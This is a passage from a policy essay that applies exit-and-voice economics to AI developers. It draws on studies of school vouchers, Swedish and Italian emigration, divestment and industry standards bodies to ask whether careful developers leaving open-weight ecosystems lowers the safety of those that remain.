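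He added that departures also change how the remaining members behave. Without the doubters who had restrained them, they hear only one side and may push one another further. He also warned that expelling dissenters too readily can unravel a group, because each expulsion shifts the group's position and makes someone else the odd one out. But he accepted that some exclusion is useful, since a technical discussion can't get far if it has to stay open to everyone.

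Suppose the five developers meet in a forum, where such influence moves each of them halfway towards the group's average. With all five present, the three less careful developers go from 6, 4 and 2 to 6, 5 and 4. If the developers at 10 and 8 have left, the other three end up at 5, 4 and 3, each a point lower. However, the two that left stay at 10 and 8 instead of falling to 8 and 7, so the five scores add up to 30 either way. If those two would have kept their scores inside the forum, the total would have been 33, and their departure would reduce it by 3. The damage from leaving therefore depends partly on how much careful members influence the others compared with how much the others influence them.

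Yudkowsky offered only anecdotes as evidence. In one, a member of a flying saucer cult walked out as soon as the saucer failed to appear. In another, followers of the novelist Ayn Rand split after a scandal, and those who stayed loyal to her reportedly became more fanatical. He also recalled a mailing list that moved to the left after a few members insulted the libertarians until most of them left. Nobody measured what members believed before and after these departures, so we can't tell how much of the change came from people leaving and how much from persuasion.

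Even the pattern Yudkowsky set out to explain is doubtful. A reader commenting on his post quoted a 2011 *Slate* article by Vaughan Bell about later studies of failed prophecies. None of the groups in those studies began the new drive for converts that the original research on the saucer cult had predicted, and most made only small changes to their beliefs. The mechanism is plausible, and the arithmetic behind the shift in the average is certain, but these cases don't establish that the remaining members go on to radicalise one another.

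### Can outsiders tell AI developers apart?

Used-car buyers judge each car by the average because they have little other information. Akerlof listed several ways markets deal with this, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. Customers can use a brand name to judge what to expect and to punish a company that disappoints them.

AI developers have brand names. A hub shows who posted each model, LMArena ranks models individually, and the Future of Life Institute grades each company separately. Governments also test some models by name. A customer who distrusts one developer can choose another on the same hub, so a careful developer can be recognised for its care without leaving, and may even benefit from being compared with the other developers there.

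These signals show ability better than safety. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but not how it would respond to a determined attacker. On a hub, a stranger can also strip the safeguards from a careful developer's model and post the result under a similar name, which would also make it hard for the developer to offer a guarantee.

The Harvard case raises another difficulty, which is that outsiders may know who is careful and still not act on it. After a serious accident caused by one developer's open-weight model, a government might impose the same restrictions on every open-weight developer. A bank might ban all open-weight models because checking them individually is too much work. A careful developer would then suffer for other developers' conduct, however well known its own record was, and would have a reason to switch to closed models.

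One departure is more likely to set off others in an industry forum than in a hub or a benchmark. A benchmark gives each model its own score, but a forum often speaks for all its members, and outsiders who can't see its discussions may give every member the same credit. Trade associations in older industries face the same problem.

So far, AI developers have not behaved much like Akerlof's car owners. If the ecosystem were unravelling, a developer that had left would be unlikely to return, yet OpenAI resumed releasing open-weight models in 2025. And when Anthropic declined to sign the letter defending open-weight models, Google and OpenAI, the companies with the next-best safety grades, still signed it. Their signatures are weak evidence against unravelling, since signing requires little of a company and both still keep their strongest models closed.

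## What do studies of schools, emigration and divestment show about those left behind?

When a group gets worse after some of its members leave, the departures may be a cause of the decline or a result of it. Parents leave schools that are already failing, and workers leave towns that are already poor. The most useful studies therefore compare places that lost more people with places that lost fewer, where the difference had little to do with how those left behind would have fared anyway. Economists have found such cases in schooling and emigration, and there is related evidence on investors and companies that sell shares or factories. Those left behind did better in some cases and worse in others.

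### Two voucher programmes

In 1981 Chile's military government began paying private schools that charged no fees the same amount per pupil as public schools. More than a thousand private schools opened, and by 1988 the share of pupils in private schools had risen from 20% to 40%. Hirschman would have expected public schools to lose their most demanding parents, while supporters of vouchers expected competition to improve public schools.

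Private schooling grew much faster in some municipalities, especially cities, than in others. Hsieh and Urquiola (2003), in *When Schools Compete, How Do They Compete?*, reasoned that if vouchers raised standards, results should have improved most where private schooling grew most. They compared about 150 municipalities and found that between 1982 and 1988 test scores rose no faster in those places, and the share of pupils repeating grades rose relative to other municipalities. Chilean pupils also did no better in 1999 than in 1970 relative to pupils in twelve other countries.

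They studied whole municipalities because the public schools' own averages would have been misleading. Suppose a town has 100 pupils, all in public schools, and half of them score 60 and half score 40. A private school opens and takes 40 of the pupils who score 60. The public average drops from 50 to 43.3, although nobody's score has changed. If the public schools then raise every remaining pupil's score by 2 points, their average is still only 45.3, which is lower than before the private school opened. The average for all the town's pupils rises from 50 to 51.2, which reflects the improvement.

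In Chile, better-off pupils left public schools for private ones. Where private schooling was more common, public school pupils came from poorer families and scored lower, relative to the municipality as a whole. This is a clear composition effect. Hsieh and Urquiola could not tell whether there was also a behavioural effect, with public schools teaching worse, because the change in pupils masked any other effect.

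They suggest two reasons why competition did so little. Municipalities rarely closed a public school that lost pupils, and the municipal budget shielded the school from the loss of income. Private schools could also choose their pupils, and most did so through parental interviews or entrance tests, which is an easier way to improve results than teaching better.

The main weakness is that private schools may have opened where public schools were already getting worse. Hsieh and Urquiola controlled for earlier trends as well as they could, and the results barely changed. A second comparison, which ran to 1996, looked even less favourable to vouchers, but by then the policy had changed. From 1993 voucher schools could charge parents a top-up fee (Murnane, Waldman and colleagues, 2016, *The Consequences of Education Voucher Reform in Chile*).

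Florida's programme was smaller and open only to low-income families. It paid for 15,585 private school places in 2002–03 and 108,098 in 2017–18, equal to almost 4% of the state's public school enrolment. *Effects of Maturing Private School Choice Programs on Public School Students* (Figlio, Hart and Karbownik, 2023) followed about 1.2 million public school children. It measured how each child's results changed as the programme grew, and compared children whose schools had many private competitors nearby in 2000, before the programme existed, with children whose schools had few.

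Pupils gained more in schools with more competitors. For every 10% growth in the programme, their reading and maths scores rose by an extra 0.5% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The programme grew almost sevenfold, so by 2013–14 the difference had reached about 14% of a standard deviation. Suspensions and absences also fell.

Unlike the Chilean study, this one can largely rule out a composition effect, because it follows the same children over time. Easier-to-teach classmates don't seem to explain the gain either, since the family backgrounds of the remaining pupils predicted almost no change in scores. Slightly smaller classes could explain about 14% of the gain. Figlio and colleagues conclude that the public schools most likely improved because they risked losing pupils. Children whose families earned too much to qualify also gained, so the schools don't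 seem to have helped only the pupils who might leave.

They also found, less encouragingly, that schools facing more competition became more likely to receive the state's top grade, but also more likely to receive one of the two lowest. Part of this may reflect changes in enrolment, since the grades cover everyone in the school. Still, it shows that a group's average can improve while its worst members become more numerous, which matters in any field where the worst members do most of the harm.

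The Florida estimates compare public schools with one another, so they could reflect falling scores where there was little competition rather than rising scores where there was more. This is unlikely, because Florida's results in national tests improved faster than the country's. The study also leaves out pupils who moved to private schools, and some research on other voucher programmes has found that such pupils did worse. The Chilean averages include the pupils who left, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other.

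But the programmes also differed in ways that should matter if Hirschman's argument is right. Better-off families left public schools in Chile but did not qualify for Florida's programme, so many of the Florida parents best placed to complain presumably stayed. Florida's school districts also lost state money when a pupil left, which gave public schools a reason to improve. Its private schools generally could not select their pupils, so public schools were less likely to lose only their best pupils.

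### Emigrants and the towns they left

About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. Many were poor workers with little political power at home. If emigration had only removed discontented people, Sweden's labour movement should have been weaker in the places they left.

Karadja and Prawitz (2018), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, found the opposite. Severe frosts between 1864 and 1867 ruined harvests and set off the first large wave of emigration. More people left when frost struck near Gothenburg or Malmö, the two main emigration ports, because the journey was cheaper. These early emigrants wrote home and sent tickets to relatives, so the same places kept losing people for decades. Karadja and Prawitz compared municipalities by the combination of frost and distance to a port, and controlled for each separately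 because a ruined harvest could change local politics even if nobody emigrated.

Doubling a municipality's emigration raised membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party by an estimated 2.3 percentage points on average between 1900 and 1920, which would move a typical municipality into the top tenth for membership. Places with more emigration also had more strikers in the general strike of 1909, higher turnout and more votes for the left. They spent more on welfare in 1918, when the votes of the richest residents still counted up to 40 times as much as other people's.

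A town's membership rate rises if people who would never have joined move away, even if nobody who stays acts differently. Karadja and Prawitz therefore recalculated the effect of emigration, assuming that none of the emigrants would have joined. The effect was still there, so some people who stayed must have acted differently.

The threat of leaving probably played a part. Employers could fire, evict and blacklist union members, but workers who could join relatives in America had less to fear. In the town of Ljusne, the main employer owned every building and banned political and union activity. When a conflict with the local Social Democrats led to dismissals in 1906, more than a hundred workers emigrated, and national newspapers covered it in a way that reflected badly on the owner. In Gehlbach's model, a better alternative makes members less likely to organise, but in Sweden it also seems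 to have made organising less dangerous. That amounts to a lower cost *w*, which makes organising more likely.

Economists dispute the Swedish result. Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in a comment also called *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, argues that correcting several errors makes the relationship disappear. According to Stockholm University's summary, the published comment criticises the choice of control variables, the calculation of statistical uncertainty and the measure of emigration. Karadja and Prawitz had already answered an earlier version in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom* (2020), saying that his own test contradicted his argument about measurement error. Whether the effect exists remains unsettled, and estimates of its size deserve little weight.

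Emigration from Italy after the 2008 financial crisis seems to have had the opposite effect. In *Does emigration delay political change?*, Anelli and Peri (2017) estimated this effect using the fact that emigrants tend to go where people from their town have gone before. A boom in Germany, for example, draws more people from an Italian town that already has many emigrants there. Where more people left, the share of young people, women and graduates among local politicians grew more slowly. Turnout was lower, parties that opposed the status quo won fewer votes, and councils were more likely to be dismissed.

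Much of this could be a composition effect. According to a summary on OUPblog, the people leaving southern Europe in these years were young and mostly highly educated, so their departure would itself leave fewer young, educated candidates for local councils. However, in related work on Italian businesses, Anelli, Basso and colleagues found that emigration also made the people who stayed less likely to start firms. This suggests that losing unusually enterprising people can change how others behave, at least in business.

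Swedish emigrants, by contrast, were young but had fairly similar occupations to the rest of the population, so their towns did not lose most of their potential leaders. The Swedish study also covers a much longer period. It finds no clear effect on labour movement membership in 1890 and 1895, more than twenty years after the first wave of emigration began, though the movement was still very small. The Italian study covers only the first years after people left, so it may have missed a later recovery.

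### Selling dirty factories

Unlike a pupil who leaves a school or an emigrant, a company that sells a factory is replaced by a buyer, and what happens next depends mainly on that buyer. Ran Duchin, Janet Gao and Qiping Xu studied sales of polluting American plants in *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (2025), using the toxic releases that plants must report to the government. Companies tended to sell when they came under environmental pressure, usually to firms under less pressure, and pollution did not fall after the sale.

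The sellers still benefited from better environmental ratings and lower compliance costs, and they talked more about sustainability to investors. Many buyers were suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners of the seller, so the seller could often keep doing business with the plant it had sold. This is close to a pure composition effect, as when developer A left with all its users.

### Selling shares or voting them

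Selling a polluter's shares is an even weaker form of exit, because the company keeps its factories and managers. Campaigners hope the company will have to offer investors a higher return, making new dirty projects too expensive. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, 2021) showed that the effect depends on how much money the divesting investors control, how large the shunned firms are, and how closely those firms' shares move with the rest of the market.

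A simple version of their model shows why the effect is small. Let *s* be the share of all invested wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold the shunned firms, *f* those firms' share of the market, and *ρ* the correlation between their returns and those of other firms. Let *P* be the extra return that investors demand for holding shares at all. If the shunned shares are about as volatile as the whole market, their required return rises by:

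*P* × *f* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *s*/(1 − *s*)

Take *P* = 6%, *f* = 5% and *ρ* = 0.9. These numbers are invented but plausible.

| Share of wealth that divests | Rise in the return that shunned firms must offer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.014 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.057 percentage points |
| 80% | 0.228 percentage points |

If investors with a fifth of the money divested from a firm, the return it had to offer would rise from 8% to 8.014%. The remaining investors need only a slightly lower price to hold a few more of its shares, because these are a close substitute for the ones they already own. Berk and van Binsbergen also studied real firms whose ethical status had changed and could not detect an effect on their cost of capital.

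Even if divestment could make capital more expensive for polluting firms, that might not help. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2022) found that dirty firms became dirtier when their financing costs rose, while clean firms improved little when theirs fell. A firm short of cash has reason to keep running old equipment that earns money now and to delay buying cleaner equipment that pays off later. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right, ordinary divestment is too weak to do much damage this way, but a campaign strong enough to raise financing costs noticeably could still make dirty firms dirtier.

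In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared divestment and boycotts with shareholder voting. In their model, people care mostly about their own wealth but may give some weight to harm done to others. If most shareholders care even slightly about that harm, a vote leads the company to the best outcome for society. Divestment and boycotts achieve this only if nearly everyone cares a great deal, because selfish investors and customers partly replace those who leave. If most shareholders are entirely selfish, the socially minded lose every vote, and divestment and boycotts do more good than voting.

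Shareholders who care only slightly about other people may still vote for a company to do less harm. Suppose, for example, that a cleaner process would cost a company $10 million and prevent $30 million of harm to other people. If 1,000 shareholders own equal stakes, each would lose $10,000, while everyone else, including the other shareholders, would gain about $20 million in total. A shareholder would vote for the cleaner process even if they valued a dollar for other people at only a tenth of a cent for themselves. Selling their stake would also cost them little, but it would do almost nothing to reduce the harm.

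This theoretical result assumes that shareholders can vote on the question and that managers obey the vote. In practice, often neither is true. The model also assumes that people vote as if their own vote will decide the outcome, which is hard to show.

### Why the results differ

Four differences between the cases seem to explain most of the disagreement. Some entries below are inferences from the circumstances, because none of the studies measured how much the leavers had complained before they left.

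| Case | Did departures hurt those in charge? | Had the leavers been speaking up? | Could those who stayed still threaten to leave? | Who took over? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilean schools | Little, since municipalities absorbed losses | Probably, as many were better off | Yes, but few schools had to respond | The same municipalities | No general gain, and a weaker pupil intake |
| Florida schools | Yes, through lost funding | Probably less, as only poorer families qualified | Yes | The same districts | Better results for those who stayed |
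| Swedish towns | Yes, employers lost workers | Some had | Yes, often with help from relatives abroad | A growing labour movement | More organisation and voting, though disputed |
| Italian towns | Probably little for sitting politicians | Probably, or they might have stood for office | Yes | Established politicians | Slower political change |
| Dirty factories | No, the seller received a price | Rarely, as the seller itself ran the plant | Not after the sale | Firms under less pressure | No fall in pollution |
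| Polluters' shares | Hardly | Some had voted or lobbied | Only weakly | Less concerned investors | Little effect |

Losing money through departures seems to matter most when leaders can also win members back. Florida's public schools could keep pupils by teaching better. The Nigerian railway in Hirschman's book also lost freight, but the treasury covered the lost revenue. Chile linked school budgets to enrolment only on paper, so the formal rule is a poor guide to whether a departure hurts anyone.

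A threat to leave can also win concessions that a completed departure cannot. Swedish employers had something to gain by treating their remaining workers better, because those workers could plainly leave too. An owner who has already sold a factory has no such leverage over the buyer. This is why a large emigration could strengthen the people left behind while the sale of a factory changed almost nothing, even though both count as exit.

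The table's six rows are limited evidence. The countries, periods and outcomes differ in many other ways, and almost any four conditions could be made to fit so few cases. The comparison between Chile and Florida is the most informative, because the institutions are similar and the differences in funding and admissions come from the rules.

### Which conditions hold in AI

The encouraging results from Florida and Sweden depend on someone losing from a departure and being able to respond, as schools do when pupils leave and employers do when workers leave. But when a careful developer stops posting on a model hub, the other developers lose a competitor and may gain its users, so they face less pressure. The closest AI parallel to Florida would be customers leaving a careless developer for a careful one. Customers can already do this, but it will reward care only if they can tell which developers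 are careful.

Employees fit the Swedish case better. AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, and a researcher with offers elsewhere can risk complaining, as a Swedish worker with a ticket to America could. The employees who backed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI were still in their jobs, which gave their employers a reason to listen that would have gone if they had resigned. But the Italian case suggests that if the few people who know how to run a demanding safety test leave, those who stay may be willing to keep standards up but unable to.

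When a careful developer gives up work that another supplier can take over, the closest comparison is selling a factory. The developer's own record improves, but the work goes to a company that may be under less pressure. Declining to release a model is different because no one else acquires the model. Other developers can fill the gap only if they can build something comparable, which takes time and money. Holding back the most capable model may therefore reduce total risk for a while, which selling a factory does not.

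Hartzmark and Shue's result suggests that isolating careless developers could do harm in another way. A developer that can't easily raise money may cut safety testing before it cuts anything that earns revenue. Nobody has measured this in AI, and a shortage of money would also leave the developer with less to spend on building dangerous models, so the net effect could be good or bad.

The argument for voting is weaker in forums than among shareholders, even though forums are where it should apply most directly. Suppose a stricter safety rule has the same costs and benefits as the cleaner process above, but five developers split the $10 million cost equally. Each would lose $2 million, and everyone else would gain $22 million. A developer would vote for the rule only if it valued a dollar to other people at about nine cents or more. For each of the 1,000 shareholders, the threshold was a twentieth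 of a cent. A majority that cares only slightly about other people would therefore be enough to change a widely owned company, but would reject the rule in a small forum.

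## What happened to other industries' standards bodies when strict members left?

AI's forums are young, but competitors in older industries have been writing their own rules for decades. Researchers have checked how members behaved in some of those industries, and the records suggest that a standards body can go wrong because of who joins as well as who leaves.

### Who joined the chemical industry's programme

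In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could decide by how much. One of the association's board members called the arrangement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", as members assessed their own progress once a year and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

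King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms, using plants' official reports of toxic releases. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated a plant's normal emissions in each year from its size and type, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

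In 1990 the members were dirtier than similar firms outside the programme, and they were concentrated in the dirtier parts of the industry. They were also larger and better known. Large firms and dirty firms probably joined for different reasons. A big company with a famous name suffers most when the public turns against the industry, so it may gain from joining even if others do little. A dirty firm looks more like everyone else once it joins, and it can point to its membership after an accident.

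This adverse selection came from who joined. In Akerlof's car market and Harvard's health plan, it came from the better members leaving. King and Lenox looked for that pattern among chemical firms and found no sign that clean members were leaving to protect their reputations, or that dirty firms were rushing to join after 1990. The few firms that left looked much like those that stayed.

Membership doesn't seem to have made firms cleaner either. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2. When King and Lenox compared individual plants, the increases were 13 and 6 points. Members also improved more slowly than similar firms in the same years, but this gap was no longer distinguishable from chance once the analysis allowed for fixed differences between firms. There is therefore better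 evidence that the programme failed to speed members up than that it slowed them down.

Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. Nash points out in *Industry Codes of Practice* that King and Lenox measured only toxic releases. Interviews at 16 firms found that all of them had become more demanding about how distributors handled their chemicals.

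### Why expulsion kept poor performers out

Whether anyone checks that members meet a programme's standard can affect which firms join. Suppose membership is worth 5 to any firm, because customers and regulators trust members more, and meeting the standard costs a clean firm 1 and a dirty firm 8. If members had to meet the standard, only clean firms would join. If nobody checks, a dirty firm can join, spend nothing on meeting the standard and gain 5, while an honest clean firm gains 4.

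Now suppose the programme catches and expels a cheating firm with probability *q*, and that expulsion costs the firm a further *D* in lost trust. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *q*) − *Dq* on average, so dirty firms stay away if:

*q* > 5/(5 + *D*)

If *D* is 5, the programme must catch more than half of the cheats. If *D* is 0 because nobody outside hears of the expulsion, the programme will still attract some cheats even if it catches almost all of them.

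In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes using data on more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. They looked at whether the firms that joined polluted more or less than those that didn't. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier firms, and another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that didn't attract dirtier firms had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

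The chemical distributors' association was one of the stricter bodies. According to Nash, it suspended several members that missed its first deadline, removed three in 1995 for refusing to take part, and later removed nine more for refusing an outside auditor's inspection. From 1999, it required every member to pass such an inspection every three years. The association never named the firms it removed, so *D* may have been small, but regular inspections made *q* high. The departures presumably also raised the average, since the firms that left were those that refused scrutiny.

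But the distributors had a special reason to accept inspections. The chemical manufacturers that supplied them already audited them, each in its own way, and could stop doing business with any that failed. One shared audit was less trouble than separate ones. Members' desire to be inspected may make a programme both stricter and cleaner, and a comparison of four programmes can't separate this from the effect of expulsion.

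*Postcards from the Edge* (Berchicci and King, 2007) reviews studies of two programmes with weak enforcement, one for Costa Rican hotels and one for American ski resorts. Participating hotels had no better environmental performance than non-participants, and participating ski resorts had worse. The US nuclear industry's safety body was more successful, which the review attributes to the threat of action by the government regulator. King and Lenox mention that this body twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

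Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 it had a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his work with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme. If so, outsiders using public data brought about improvements that no internal critic had managed. They could do this because the law required every large plant to publish its emissions.

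### The Kimberley Process and conflict diamonds

Under the Kimberley Process, more than 75 countries certify that their rough diamonds are not conflict diamonds, which the scheme defines as those that rebel movements use to fund wars against legitimate governments. Governments run the scheme, and industry and campaign groups take part as observers. Global Witness, a campaign group that had exposed the trade in conflict diamonds in 1998, helped to set up the scheme in 2003. The definition doesn't cover violence by governments, and this became the main dispute after Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed around 200 miners.

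In June 2011 the campaign groups walked out of a Kimberley Process meeting in Kinshasa, and Global Witness (2011) said it was no longer confident that the scheme was willing or able to break the link between diamonds and abuses. That November the scheme let two companies export diamonds from Marange, and Global Witness resigned in December. Campbell's *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process* describes the Marange decision as the immediate provocation. In its resignation statement, Global Witness also blamed the scheme for failing to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and years of open rule-breaking by Venezuela.

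The head of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, replied that nobody can contribute to a process they have left, according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme*. *Some Thoughts On Global Witness, The Kimberley Process And All That*, a commentary published by Fair Jewelry Action, accepted nearly all of the criticism but argued that the scheme had real powers and could still be made to work.

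The next few years partly test that argument, because the other campaign groups stayed. One of them, Partnership Africa Canada, had worked on conflict diamonds for as long as Global Witness. Both it and the US, which chaired the scheme in 2012, pressed for a wider definition without success. Partnership Africa Canada, by then called IMPACT, left in December 2017, and another round of reform talks ended in 2019 with the definition unchanged.

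The scheme kept operating after Global Witness left. In 2013, for example, it suspended the Central African Republic after rebels took power there, the kind of case its narrow definition covers. But it didn't become stricter about governments, and it probably wouldn't have done so if Global Witness had stayed. Decisions need a consensus among the member governments, so a few that benefit from the narrow definition can block any change. Global Witness had no vote, and it said it would keep working with the groups that remained. The scheme lost a well-known critic from its meetings, and some of the credibility that the critic's participation had given its certificates.

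### Copy protection at the W3C

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets the technical standards that let the same web page work in different browsers. In 2013 it began work on a proposed standard for playing copy-protected video in browsers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the W3C that year to oppose it. American law can make it illegal to bypass copy protection even for a harmless purpose, and the EFF feared that companies would use the law against people who looked for security flaws in browsers.

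EFF later proposed a compromise in which the W3C could approve the standard if its members promised not to sue people who bypassed the protection for otherwise lawful purposes, such as security research or making videos accessible to disabled people. The W3C's leaders approved the standard in July 2017 without the promise. EFF appealed, but members backed the standard by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstaining. The W3C published it on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day.

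The W3C did not add the promise after EFF left, but EFF had already lost the vote. The main browsers supported the technology before the vote, and their makers could have kept using it without the W3C's approval. EFF's departure also made little difference to the balance of votes. Excluding abstentions, opponents had cast 34.5% of the votes, and would have cast 34.1% without EFF.

Counting votes may understate the loss, because EFF had drafted the compromise and rallied other members behind it. Without an organiser, the fifty-six opponents were weaker than their share of the vote suggests. This may also apply to campaign groups in AI forums, such as Access Now, which resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020. These groups rarely have many votes, and most of their influence comes from doing work that other members lack the time or inclination to do.

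### The banks that left because the rules were too strict

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with the backing of the United Nations. Its members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, and to set interim targets consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. At its height it had more than 140 members. In 2024 it extended its rules on targets to cover the bonds and shares that banks help companies sell, as well as loans.

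Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, and the other five of the six largest US banks followed by early January. Large Canadian and Japanese banks left over the next few months. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to drop the requirement to align with limiting warming to 1.5°C, so that banks could aim for well below 2°C instead. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. The alliance suspended its work in August and closed in October, but its guidance remained available to any bank.

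A few strict members left too. GLS Bank, a German ethical bank, had resigned in 2023 because other members were still financing new fossil fuel projects. Triodos, a Dutch ethical bank, left in 2025 after the vote to loosen the rules. Both were tiny compared with the American banks, and the alliance probably would not have survived even if they had stayed.

The alliance loosened its rules after reluctant members left, although such departures should make rules stricter if members simply vote for the rule they prefer. Suppose nine banks prefer levels of strictness from 1 to 9, and the middle preference, 5, becomes the rule. If the banks at 1, 2 and 3 leave, the middle preference rises to 6.5. The alliance probably moved in the opposite direction because its members cared about what their competitors did. If a bank turns down an oil company and a rival outside the alliance makes the loan, the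 bank loses the business and achieves little. The remaining members also had reason to fear that more banks would leave, and looser rules were a way to keep them.

So reluctant members can weaken a standard by leaving or by threatening to leave. In Gehlbach's model, too, members with a better alternative can get better terms. The largest banks had a very good alternative, because the alliance needed them more than they needed it.

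Politics would probably have weakened the alliance anyway. Republican officials in the US had accused its members of illegally coordinating against fossil fuel companies, and the first departures came a month after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. This pressure could have driven some banks out and made the rest want looser rules. The looser rule alone doesn't show that banks lent differently. Several banks that left said they would keep their own climate targets, although Wells Fargo dropped its targets within months.

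### Did the standards fall before or after the exits?

| Body | Before the exit | Who left | After the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | Allowed exports from Marange, November 2011 | Global Witness, December 2011 | Kept the narrow definition |
| Kimberley Process | Had still not widened the definition | IMPACT, December 2017 | Reform talks failed, 2019 |
| W3C | Approved the standard without the promise, July 2017 | EFF, September 2017 | Did not add the promise |
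| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Extended its rules, 2024 | Large US banks, December 2024 to January 2025 | Dropped the 1.5°C requirement, April 2025 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Dropped the 1.5°C requirement, April 2025 | Triodos, 2025 | Closed, October 2025 |

The strict members left after the decisions they objected to had gone against them. Anyone who looked only at the years after Global Witness or EFF resigned would find a weak standard and might blame the resignation. That would be reverse causation, because the weakening led to the resignation. Of the members in the table, only the large US banks left before the rules got weaker, and they left because they found membership too burdensome.

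A strict member may see a decline coming and leave before it shows, which would make the exit look like the cause. An exit caused by decline can also make the decline worse, as Hirschman thought happened on the Nigerian railway. The Kimberley Process failed to reform for years after Global Witness left, and one more determined critic might have made some difference. But the groups that stayed tried for six years and also failed, so the effect of Global Witness's exit was probably small.

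None of these strict members left for a reason unrelated to the standards body's rules, such as a merger or a budget cut. We would need such a case to separate cause from effect, as the Swedish study tried to do with frosts.

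## Did open-weight models become less safe when cautious developers held back?

OpenAI released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025. Anthropic has never released one, and in April 2026 Meta kept the weights of its newest model closed. Meanwhile, other developers' open-weight models became good enough at hacking to worry governments, and their safeguards remained easy to remove. This fits the prediction that standards fall after an exit, but most of it would probably have happened anyway, because AI models of every kind became more capable and Chinese developers had taken the lead in open-weight models before Meta's decision.

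### Who left, who returned and who never took part

| Date | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2, its last open-weight language model for almost six years |
| February 2023 | Meta | Llama, the first of several open-weight generations |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss, open-weight, in two sizes |
| November 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking, open-weight |
| April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark, closed |
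| June 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.2, open-weight |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, open-weight |
| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer, small open-weight models |
| By early September 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.3, open-weight |
| October 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the weights following in November |

Meta left after years of regular open releases, for reasons that had little to do with safety. Critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers, and Meta then reorganised its AI labs at great expense. According to *Life After Llama*, an article on the change of strategy, Muse Spark served Meta's product plans, such as camera-equipped glasses and answers to health questions, and positioned the company to compete for business customers.

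Meta's return was also largely commercial. Muse Glimmer is a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and Meta said it would also open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, adds that Meta's recent models had performed worse than its rivals', and that openness gave it a way to stand out and a political argument for government support.

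The groups' own standards caused the exits from the Kimberley Process and the W3C, whereas a departure for commercial reasons is mostly independent of such standards. Unfortunately, Meta is a poor example of a careful organisation, because the Future of Life Institute graded it only slightly above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which makes the Qwen models. Meta's exit would have slightly lowered the average care of open-weight developers, purely by changing which developers were in the group.

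Google keeps its strongest models closed but has also released smaller open-weight ones, so the open-weight ecosystem never lost all of its better-graded developers.

### Where the users went

Llama was the usual choice among early open-weight language models until Qwen replaced it during 2025. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, which tracked 1,152 models, found that in December 2025 people downloaded Qwen models more often than those of all the other tracked organisations combined. DeepSeek and Meta came next. Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models have attracted most of the recent safety testing, had very few downloads by comparison.

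Most of this demand is for small models. Five Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) had more downloads that month than all models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and the Chinese developer MiniMax combined. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer.

Llama was still the most downloaded Western family, although Meta no longer updated or supported it. As expected when a developer leaves a hub, the old models stayed in use without new fixes. But OpenAI's return shows how fast a more careful developer can win users back. By the end of 2025, its two gpt-oss models had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that, in the first month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads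 as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had more than twice as many as R1.

These counts are rough because Hugging Face records any web request for a model's files as a download. They also don't show whether gpt-oss users would otherwise have picked a riskier model. In the example of developers A, B and C, that choice had the largest effect on total harm.

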